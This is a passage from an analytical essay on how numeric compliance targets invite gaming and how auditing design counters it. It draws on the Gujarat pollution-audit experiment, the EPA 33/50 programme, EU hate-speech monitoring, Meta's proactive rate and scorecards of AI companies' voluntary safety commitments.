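|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 16 | 16 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Bonus for prompt filling | 36 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Because of the bonus, she works four more hours, and the output the hospital measures rises by half, from 4 to 6, but the total benefit falls by a quarter. She would have to spend 64 hours a week filling prescriptions to do as much good as she did in 32 hours of mixed work.

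Checking disappears entirely because an extra hour tires her equally whichever task she spends it on. If an hour of filling earns her *α*₁ and an hour of checking earns *α*₂, she will do both only if *α*₁ = *α*₂. The hospital can't measure checking, so *α*₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for filling makes filling the better-paid use of every hour. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract even when an employer has a good measure of part of the job. An employer can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measured work and another a salary for the unmeasured work.

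Real pharmacists don't want to harm patients, so few would stop checking. The model predicts which way effort will shift, but not how far. Kelman and Friedman found no sign that English hospitals neglected unmeasured work under the four-hour target.

Manheim (2023) applies similar reasoning to schools in *Building less-flawed metrics*. If reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for 0%. Even a crude measure of the missing subjects, such as the hours of art taught, would reduce the pressure to drop them. But extra measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them, as when pupils cheat in every exam.

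### Notches and graduated rewards

The incentive also depends on how sharply the reward changes with the result. Suppose a regulator fines a company £1 million for missing a 95% target, and 946 of the company's 1,000 cases pass. Four more passes would save it £1 million, or £250,000 each. If only 800 cases had passed, the company would gain nothing from the next 149 passes, and if 990 had passed, it could let 40 of those cases fail without being fined.

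If the regulator instead charges £20,000 for every failure, the first company owes £1.08 million, but each false pass saves it only £20,000. The company with 800 passes now has a reason to improve. However, every company also gains from every false pass, however far it is from the target, which is why China's notch for research spending could cost less than an ordinary tax credit.

Even when the reward rises gradually with the percentage of cases that meet a target, each case still passes or fails at a fixed limit. Chinese cities earned points for each extra blue-sky day, but their pollution readings still showed suspicious breaks at the daily limit. To remove that limit, an overseer would have to reward the underlying quantity, such as average pollution or total waiting time. Such a measure is harder to explain to the public, and many small improvements could hide a few disastrous cases.

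Manheim sees one advantage in a fixed standard. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a set number of sales has less reason to steal colleagues' credit or pester customers than one whose pay rises with every sale. But people may treat a limit as something to aim for. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from Steven Shorrock, who writes about safety. After regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

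### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is the holding back of performance now to avoid a harder target later, as the Soviet factory director did. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this in 1980. Suppose a factory earns a bonus *b* for each unit it produces above its target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction *λ* of the surplus. An extra unit earns *b* this year but reduces the bonus in every later year. If the director discounts future income at a rate *r* per year, the extra unit is worth only:

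*b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*)

With a bonus of £100 per unit, a discount rate of 10% and a planner who adds 40% of any surplus to the next target, an extra unit is worth £100 × 0.1/0.5 = £20 to the director. The director will refuse to produce a unit that takes £30 worth of effort, even though the planner offers £100 for it.

A planner can avoid this by fixing targets several years ahead, but a target that turns out to be too easy will stay that way for years. The ratchet also has less effect on a director who expects to change jobs soon, because someone else will have to meet the higher target.

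### Features, counters and their costs

The table covers seven features that a percent-of-target indicator may have, drawing on this reasoning and on experience from hospitals, air monitoring, climate policy and taxation.

| Design feature | Why it invites gaming | What counters it | What the counter costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Changing a record is cheaper than improving the work | Automatic reporting, or outsiders who repeat some measurements without warning | Equipment and staff; people can still tamper with what a sensor measures |
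| An all-or-nothing target | A few cases near the line decide the whole reward | A graduated reward, and publication of the full range of results | Every false pass now earns something; the result is harder to explain |
| Discretionary exclusions | Removing a failure raises the percentage almost as much as correcting it | A closed list of exclusions, and a published count of the cases removed | Some failures that were nobody's fault; new categories to exploit |
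| A movable baseline | A new starting point can create progress on paper | A baseline fixed in advance, with results on both versions if it has to change | An honest mistake in the baseline distorts the figures for years |
| Announced measurement | The body can behave well only while someone is measuring | Continuous or unannounced measurement | More equipment or more visits, some of them wasted |
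| One indicator for many aims | Effort moves away from whatever the indicator omits | Several measures, even rough ones, or a weaker reward | More data to collect and check; less clarity about priorities |
| A judge who gains from a pass | The judge may overlook failures or loosen the terms | A judge whom someone else appoints and pays, with checks on the judge's work | Higher fees; a new judge may know less and has interests too |

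Some of these remedies create new opportunities for gaming. Hood and Piotrowska found that when the British government created special categories to control its spending, officials could exploit the new boundaries between them. If a category is "protected" from cuts, for example, officials have a reason to classify as much spending as possible under it. A closed list of exclusions could have the same effect. If a hospital may exclude only patients who miss an appointment, its staff have a new reason to record appointments as missed.

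Changing who judges compliance can also shift the conflict of interest to the new judge. The Regulatory Review summarises research by the legal scholar Galit Sarfaty on the indicators that companies use to report their social and environmental performance. She warns that the organisations that design these indicators and the accounting firms that check the reports have motives of their own. She recommends monitoring the accountants' objectivity and reading the numbers alongside qualitative information.

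Most of the remedies in the table rest on reasoning or a few cases. Automatic reporting has better support, because reported pollution in China jumped when cities adopted it. A randomised experiment in India gives the best evidence for changing who appoints, pays and checks whoever judges compliance.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules seemed strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

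Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

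The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of one of these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would choose.
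4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the control plants, and the researchers did not tell the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. These are the results for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

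| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were crowded just below the limit, but the back-check readings were not. If the crowding had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, it should have appeared in both.

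Across all the air and water pollutants studied, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, whereas back-checks were unannounced, so some plants may really have been cleaner on audit days. This could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but probably not most of it. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, and Duflo and colleagues expected such clean-ups to be more common under the new system, where readings mattered more.

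### Less pollution but a lower compliance rate

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the extreme readings were probably real, because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

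The proportion of readings that complied with the law rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 57%, which could have been due to chance. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear once the board could expect accurate reports, because it rarely imposed its harshest penalties, a closure warning or the loss of electricity, for small violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received these penalties in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

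A regulator that judged the reform by a percent-of-target indicator would have thought it a failure. Auditors reported that about 83% of readings complied under the old system and about 68% under the new one. The published figure would have fallen by 15 percentage points because auditors had become more honest, even though the plants were becoming cleaner.

Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the results suggest that under the old system these included especially dirty plants. Random assignment makes auditors more honest about the plants they visit, but a regulator still has to pursue the plants that never submit a report.

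### Which parts of the new system mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of how much they were paid, since auditors under the new system earned nearly twice the usual fee.

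The evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker because the bonus began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group and the existing trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, but reported pollution did not jump at the control plants. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a surprise back-check.

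Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a higher fee is just extra income. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements may still invent them. This argument seems plausible, which is a reason not to cite Gujarat as evidence for any one part alone. If an outside body appoints a company's auditor but never re-checks the readings, it has not adopted the system that worked, and the same would apply to auditors of AI companies.

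The researchers estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". Increasing inspections alone, which the same team tested in a separate experiment, appears to be less cost-effective. According to a grant report reposted on Grantome, the gains were costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

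The development blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the comparison was a straw man. It argued that independent auditors will obviously do better than auditors whom the plants choose and pay, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. That example undermines the researchers' claim that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. But the study also measured the size of the improvement, a four-fifths reduction in false compliance. The blog conceded that the study helped overcome resistance inside the board.

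Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* credits the experiment with informing the change. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

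India's government has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Rules it issued in August 2025 assign registered environmental auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on transparency and on who has authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

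### Secret, random and shifting measures

The Gujarat system made false reports riskier but left the pollution limits unchanged and public. Manheim proposes going further by making the measure itself harder to predict.

An overseer can keep the measure secret, so that people have to pursue the goal as they understand it. This works best when everyone knows the goal, as with an exam that has a public syllabus but secret questions. The measure tends not to stay secret, because people work it out from who gets rewarded, and managers or regulators whose own performance depends on the results may leak it. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

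An overseer can also choose the measure at random. Suppose an organisation can earn £100,000 for a good result, and faking each measure costs £50,000. If it knows which measure will count, it can make a profit of £50,000 by faking that one. If the overseer will draw one of five published measures at the end of the year, faking one earns an expected reward of only £20,000, and faking all five costs £250,000. A real improvement that costs £80,000 and raises all five is still worth making.

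The lottery works in this example because the improvement raises every measure while each trick raises only one. It would achieve nothing if a single false entry could raise all five. It would also discourage an improvement that raised only one measure, just as it discourages the tricks.

Manheim also proposes choosing the measure after the work is done, when the overseer can see which figures people have gamed and ignore them. But the overseer could then also choose whichever measure supports a verdict it has already reached. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures on a list published in advance, and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party.

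### Fairness and enforcement

Manheim acknowledges that all these methods can be unfair, or seem so. A hospital can't plan its staffing around a standard it hasn't seen, and two hospitals with identical results could receive different rewards because of a random draw. The law sometimes requires transparency, and Manheim thinks public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private employers do. Enforcement is also harder, because a company fined under a measure chosen afterwards can argue that it never had a chance to comply, and a court may well agree.

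These objections are strongest when the overseer hides or changes the standard, and much weaker when it hides only which cases it will check. Plants in Gujarat knew the legal limits, and auditors knew that colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings, so neither could complain of a secret rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency likewise kept its air-quality limits public when it agreed to stop publishing its monitoring calendar. For most regulators, a public standard with secret sampling is better than a secret standard.

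A body that writes its own indicator and collects its own data can't use either kind of secrecy, because it can't hide the measure from itself. It can still follow another of Manheim's suggestions and imagine before launch how someone would game the measure, then change the design accordingly. This takes little effort, but it works only if the body is willing to look for weaknesses it might later benefit from.

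An overseer can also stop attaching rewards to the figure and use it only to find problems. For instance, a hospital might use waiting times to decide which departments need help, without fining any of them. Manheim illustrates how hard it is to keep to this with the phonics check, a reading test for children in their first year of formal schooling in England. The test helped identify children at risk of falling behind, but officials soon began using it to grade teachers and schools.

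## Numeric targets in voluntary programmes before AI

In 1991 the EPA asked American industrial companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The national goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988 levels. The agency's head, William Reilly, called this 33/50 programme "a promising experiment" in an early EPA announcement. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) explains that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. Participants got publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information.

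Larger industrial plants already had to report their releases of these chemicals every year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they joined the programme. The EPA's final account (1999) used this register to show that releases, including waste sent away for treatment or disposal, fell by 50% a year ahead of schedule, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994.

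### A baseline three years before the programme

The programme began in February 1991, but its results included all the reductions companies had made in 1989 and 1990. Releases had fallen by 15% by the end of 1990, so whether the programme met its goals depends on which baseline is used.

| Measured from | Cut by 1992 (goal: 33%) | Cut by 1995 (goal: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 40% | 55% |
| 1990 | 29% | 47% |

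*Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, gives EPA officials' two reasons for choosing 1988 as the baseline. The 1988 data were the most accurate and current available when the programme started, and the officials wanted to recognise companies that had made cuts on their own before the launch. But the early baseline also made the goals much easier to meet. Releases fell by about 8% a year from 1988 to 1990. If they had kept falling at that rate without any programme, they would have reached about 832 million pounds in 1995, or 44% below 1988. Two years of data can't establish a trend, but they suggest that meeting the 50% goal required only slightly larger cuts than were already happening.

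The companies' own pledges had the same weakness. Companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 levels promised to cut 370 million pounds in total. By 1990, before anyone had invited them to join, they had already cut 164 million pounds, equal to 44% of what they later promised.

Companies could set goals above or below the national ones and choose a later baseline. Some promised only to cut releases relative to production, and others gave no number. The companies with measurable pledges together achieved 137% of what they had promised, even though 186 companies out of 779 missed their own pledge.

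### Separating the programme from the trend

A second GAO report from the same month, also titled *Toxic Substances* (1994), concluded that most of the reductions reported by 1992 could not readily be attributed to the programme. About 40% of the reductions occurred before the programme began, and 26% came from companies that never joined. The GAO added that the programme would have missed its interim goal without the non-members' cuts. This test is rather harsh on the programme, because the goal was to cut all companies' releases by a third. Members produced only about 62% of those releases, and they had cut their own by nearly half.

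Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47%, while releases of the other chemicals in the register fell by 25%. Both groups had fallen at almost the same rate in the two years before, so the EPA could cite the difference as evidence in its favour. Part of the difference came from a law, however. The United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals from 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, and releases of the other 15 fell by 40%, which is still well above 25%. The EPA also says that these 15 met the 50% goal by 1995, but its own data show a fall of 49.9% since 1988, so they reached the goal only by rounding, and not a year early.

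The EPA also compared members with non-members, and found that members cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995 and non-members by 36%. But yearly rates calculated from the EPA's totals show that members had been cutting faster before the programme existed.

| | Average yearly fall, 1988–90 | Average yearly fall, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Companies that did not | 3.6% | 8.5% |

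Both groups sped up after 1990, the non-members slightly more. On this evidence, joining made little difference. The EPA believed the programme had also influenced some non-members, which would mean the comparison understates the programme's effect. Some companies may also have acted early because they expected new air-pollution rules.

Economists using more careful methods disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) found that it did. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, attributed the fall between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme.

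Participation is hard to measure because the EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In a preliminary draft, Bi and Khanna (2008) (Madhu Khanna, not Vidovic's co-author Neha Khanna) matched 5,832 plants to member companies and found that only 1,033 had joined, so studies that counted all of them had overstated participation more than fivefold. Their published study, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2012), found that releases fell significantly faster at plants that took part.

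The 2011 study by Vidovic and Khanna also used data on individual plants and found no such effect. It compared 2,034 plants, all owned by companies that had joined, according to whether each plant had made its own commitment. This avoids crediting the programme with reductions that happened because greener companies were more likely to join. But if head office ordered every plant to cut its releases after the company joined, plants with and without their own commitments would improve together, and the comparison would miss the effect. Bi and Khanna also included plants whose companies had not joined. Their comparison can detect a company-wide effect, but it depends more on statistical corrections for differences between companies that volunteer and those that don't.

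The programme may have had some effect at participating plants, but probably much less than the published 50%. That figure measured the fall in reported releases, but many readers would have taken it as a measure of what the promises had achieved.

### Checking the reports against the air

All of these studies relied on figures that the plants supplied. Neither the EPA nor the states had to check them, and the GAO found that some of the reductions in the register did not reflect any real fall in releases. In one case, the EPA told plants that they could report ammonium sulfate as ammonia, because ammonia was the substance of concern. Reported releases of ammonium sulfate dropped from over 600 million pounds in 1988 to 17.7 million in 1990, while those of ammonia rose by about 190 million. The net reduction of about 400 million pounds made up over 27% of the fall in the whole register between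 1988 and 1991. Ammonium sulfate was not one of the 17 chemicals, but plants estimated their releases of those too, and they could change their method from year to year. A Virginia plant cut its reported methanol releases from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million by changing its method, without releasing any less.

The 33/50 figures also left out waste that plants sent off-site for recycling or for burning as fuel. A plant could therefore send its used solvent to a recycler instead of a treatment facility and improve its figure, even if it used as much solvent as before. The EPA accepted recycling, although it had hoped companies would stop creating the waste.

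In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the register by comparing the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations. A mismatch at a single monitor proves little, since wind and other sources of pollution affect its readings, but real cuts of that size should be visible across many places.

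De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers, using a pattern called Benford's law. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, the first digit is *d* with probability:

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30.1% of the numbers should therefore begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

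The test works like this:

1. Check that the first digits of the monitor readings for a chemical become steadily rarer from 1 to 9. Some sets of honest figures don't follow the law, and this step shows whether it is reasonable to expect the pattern.
2. Count the first digits of the releases that plants reported for the same chemical. In 1,000 reports, about 301 should begin with 1 and about 46 with 9.
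3. Ask whether the difference between the expected and actual counts is too large to be due to chance.

Reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, failed the first-digit test, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for them. The failure doesn't prove that the plants lied, because rough guesses and rounding can also distort first digits.

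A test based on Benford's law also can't detect consistent under-reporting. If every plant halved its true figure, the first digits would still follow the law, because the pattern doesn't depend on the units or scale of the numbers. The two checks are more useful together than either is alone, because the digit test can detect invented numbers and the air monitors can detect consistent under-reporting if it changes over time.

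The problem may have lessened later. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) also applied Benford's law to lead, in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. Errors can also make polluters look worse than they are. The investigative news organisation ProPublica followed up apparently dangerous emissions in the EPA's data and found that they had never happened.

### The EU's test of hate-speech notices

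The European Union's code of conduct on illegal hate speech relied on data collected outside the companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in May 2016, and other platforms joined later. Signatories promised to review the majority of valid notices about illegal hate speech within 24 hours.

To check this, the European Commission had charities and public bodies in many member states report posts to the platforms over about six weeks and record what happened. They sent some notices as ordinary users and others through special channels for trusted organisations. The companies knew the Commission ran these tests and could recognise the organisations that used the special channels, so they could have dealt with those notices first. Notices from ordinary accounts were harder to single out, so they made a better test.

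The Commission published these results:

| Test period | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Together, the companies kept their promise in every round from 2017, including the last, when 64% was still a majority. Reporting only "target met" would have hidden a fall of 26 percentage points. The mix of platforms and organisations also changed between rounds, so the figures don't track a fixed group of companies.

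The 24-hour figure measures only how quickly a platform reviews notices, so a platform could reach 100% by rejecting every notice within an hour. The removal rate helps to rule that out, but a higher rate isn't always better, because some of the posts the organisations reported may have been legal. Neither figure measures how much hate speech went unreported.

A revised code followed in January 2025, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Its signatories promise their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The combined result for 2022 would have fallen just short of that target. Signing is still voluntary, but the act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, which also covers their commitments under such codes. Regulators can also consider a platform's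 participation when judging whether it is doing enough to reduce the risks it creates.

### Meta's proactive rate

Since 2018, Facebook's owner, now called Meta, has published its own "proactive rate" for hate speech, which is the share of the posts it acts on that it found before any user reported them. Facebook reported a rate of about 97% for the last quarter of 2020.

The denominator of this figure contains only posts that the company acted on, so a high percentage doesn't show that it caught nearly all hate speech. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts in a month. The company finds and removes 3,880 itself, and removes another 120 after users report them.

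| What the company does | Found first by the company | Removed after a report | Proactive rate | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,880 | 120 | 97% | 96,000 |
| Ignores users' reports | 3,880 | 0 | 100% | 96,120 |
| Acts on many more reports | 3,880 | 2,000 | 66% | 94,120 |

The rate reaches 100% when the company ignores its users, and drops by a third when it removes more hate speech. Even if an auditor confirmed every number in the calculation, the percentage would not measure how much hate speech remained.

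The example is close to Facebook's own estimate. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents estimating that Facebook acted on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform.

Facebook replied that people should look at prevalence, the share of all content views that are of hate speech. To estimate it, the company has reviewers judge the content seen in a sample of views. For the last quarter of 2020 it reported 0.07–0.08%, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. If each of the 96,000 posts left up in the example had 100 views, out of 12 billion views in total, prevalence would be 0.08%.

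Prevalence is the better measure because it rises when the company misses hate speech. It also gives more weight to posts that more people see. But a tiny percentage of a huge number of views can still be a lot of hate speech, and the percentage falls when views of other content rise. The company also decides what counts as hate speech. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, so posts that it now allows no longer add to prevalence.

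### What made a voluntary figure informative

The most useful feature of the 33/50 programme was a legal reporting requirement that the EPA hadn't designed for it. The law also covered non-members, so researchers could compare them with members to study what would have happened without the promise. The EU code had no such comparison, so its results show whether platforms kept their commitments but not whether they would have reviewed notices just as quickly without them.

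Outside control over which cases counted mattered at least as much. The European platforms could not choose which notices the charities sent, and their published results got worse for two rounds in a row. A company that controls the sample can usually avoid such a decline. Meta's proactive rate had neither feature, since the company decided which posts entered the denominator.

Readers can tell little about a company's effort from even a well-measured percentage unless they also know how close the company was to the target before it made the promise. The target of "the majority within 24 hours" was so modest that platforms could let their performance fall by more than a quarter and still meet it. The 33/50 goals were also modest, given their baseline.

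## Scorecards of AI companies' safety commitments

Meta calculates its own proactive rate, but outsiders have produced most of the percentages that describe AI companies' safety promises. They break a promise into a list of criteria, look for evidence that each company meets them, and add up the points they award. The companies themselves publish most of that evidence.

### Eight promises, 30 indicators

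In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House set out the commitments in three pages and didn't specify what would count as keeping them.

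*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. It scores 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

1. They gathered documents that each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
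2. Two of the researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. A 1 meant that the documents showed the company had done what the phrase described.
3. Where the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and chose a final score.
4. They divided each company's points by 30.

OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83%, and Apple last with four, or 13%. The average was between 52% and 54%, depending on the version of the paper. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%.

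These scores date from when OpenAI's main model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5, and they don't cover anything the companies have published since.

### How Anthropic scored 80%

| Commitment | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangers | 3 of 3 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 of 4 |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 |
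| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 24 of 30 |

One security indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal the weights. Anthropic received the point because its safety policy indicated that it had one. Another indicator is whether only staff who need access to the weights have it. Anthropic received nothing for this one because the same policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention the weights. One more sentence in the policy would probably have earned Anthropic a 25th point and a tie with OpenAI for first place, even if nobody's access had changed.

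Each indicator counts equally, so a commitment's influence depends on how many indicators the researchers derived from it. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total and the security of model weights 10%. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell the product, and a company gets as much credit for this as for guarding against theft.

If the eight commitments are weighted equally instead, Anthropic's score falls to 77% and the average to 49%, and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place. The White House never said which commitments mattered most, so neither set of weights is the correct one.

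Anthropic got four points by default for marking audio and images, because it made no models that produce them. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Eight of the 16 companies made no such models, and all eight got full marks for that commitment.

The average security score depends on the treatment of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues didn't regard it as a developer of frontier models, and their detailed scores give it all three security points by default, but their summary lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. The 16 companies could earn 48 security points in total. The summary's average of 17% counts eight points, leaving out Palantir's three, while the 23% in the results section counts all 11. It would be better to exclude a company from an indicator that doesn't apply to it, which here would give eight points out of 45, or 18%.

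### How far the scorers agreed

The two researchers initially gave the same score in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people would often agree on a yes-or-no question by luck. If each had handed out points at random at about the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed half the time:

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

They therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance (25.6 of the remaining 50 percentage points).

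Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. The companies committed, for example, to "protecting children" without saying from what or how. Wang and colleagues decided to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta therefore got the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Another team could reasonably have given Meta a zero. The researchers published their reason and sources for every score, so readers who disagree can recalculate the total.

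### When silence is a breach

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It shows a broken promise only if the company had promised to publish that evidence, and just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required this. A company may guard its weights well but publish nothing about it, perhaps because the details would help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security and is weak evidence of how secure they were.

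Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made their promises in public and claim to support transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could say more without much risk. That is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't make a missing document evidence of bad security.

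The same caution applies to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases, or about 31. The developers of the rest may have tested their models privately or not at all. The percentage also depends on what counts as a release, since one model issued in ten sizes could count as one release or ten. And a developer that keeps its results private has broken a promise only if it promised to publish them.

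At a summit in Seoul in 2024, or in some cases later, companies committed to publishing frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would trigger particular safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 companies that had published one by the time of the assessment, and their median score was 18%. It did not score the six that had broken their commitment by not publishing. If those six had been counted as zeros, the median would have been 13.5%.

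Leaving out companies that published no framework makes sense if the aim is to rate the published frameworks. But it means that a company with a weak framework gets a low score, while one that breaks its promise by publishing nothing gets no score.

### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared what companies promised in their frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They didn't assess whether companies had kept their promises.

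One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, which it could express as a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage or a described scenario. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and the higher scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by importance, and each group counts for a quarter of the total.

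| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of the 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic leads narrowly, but if governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

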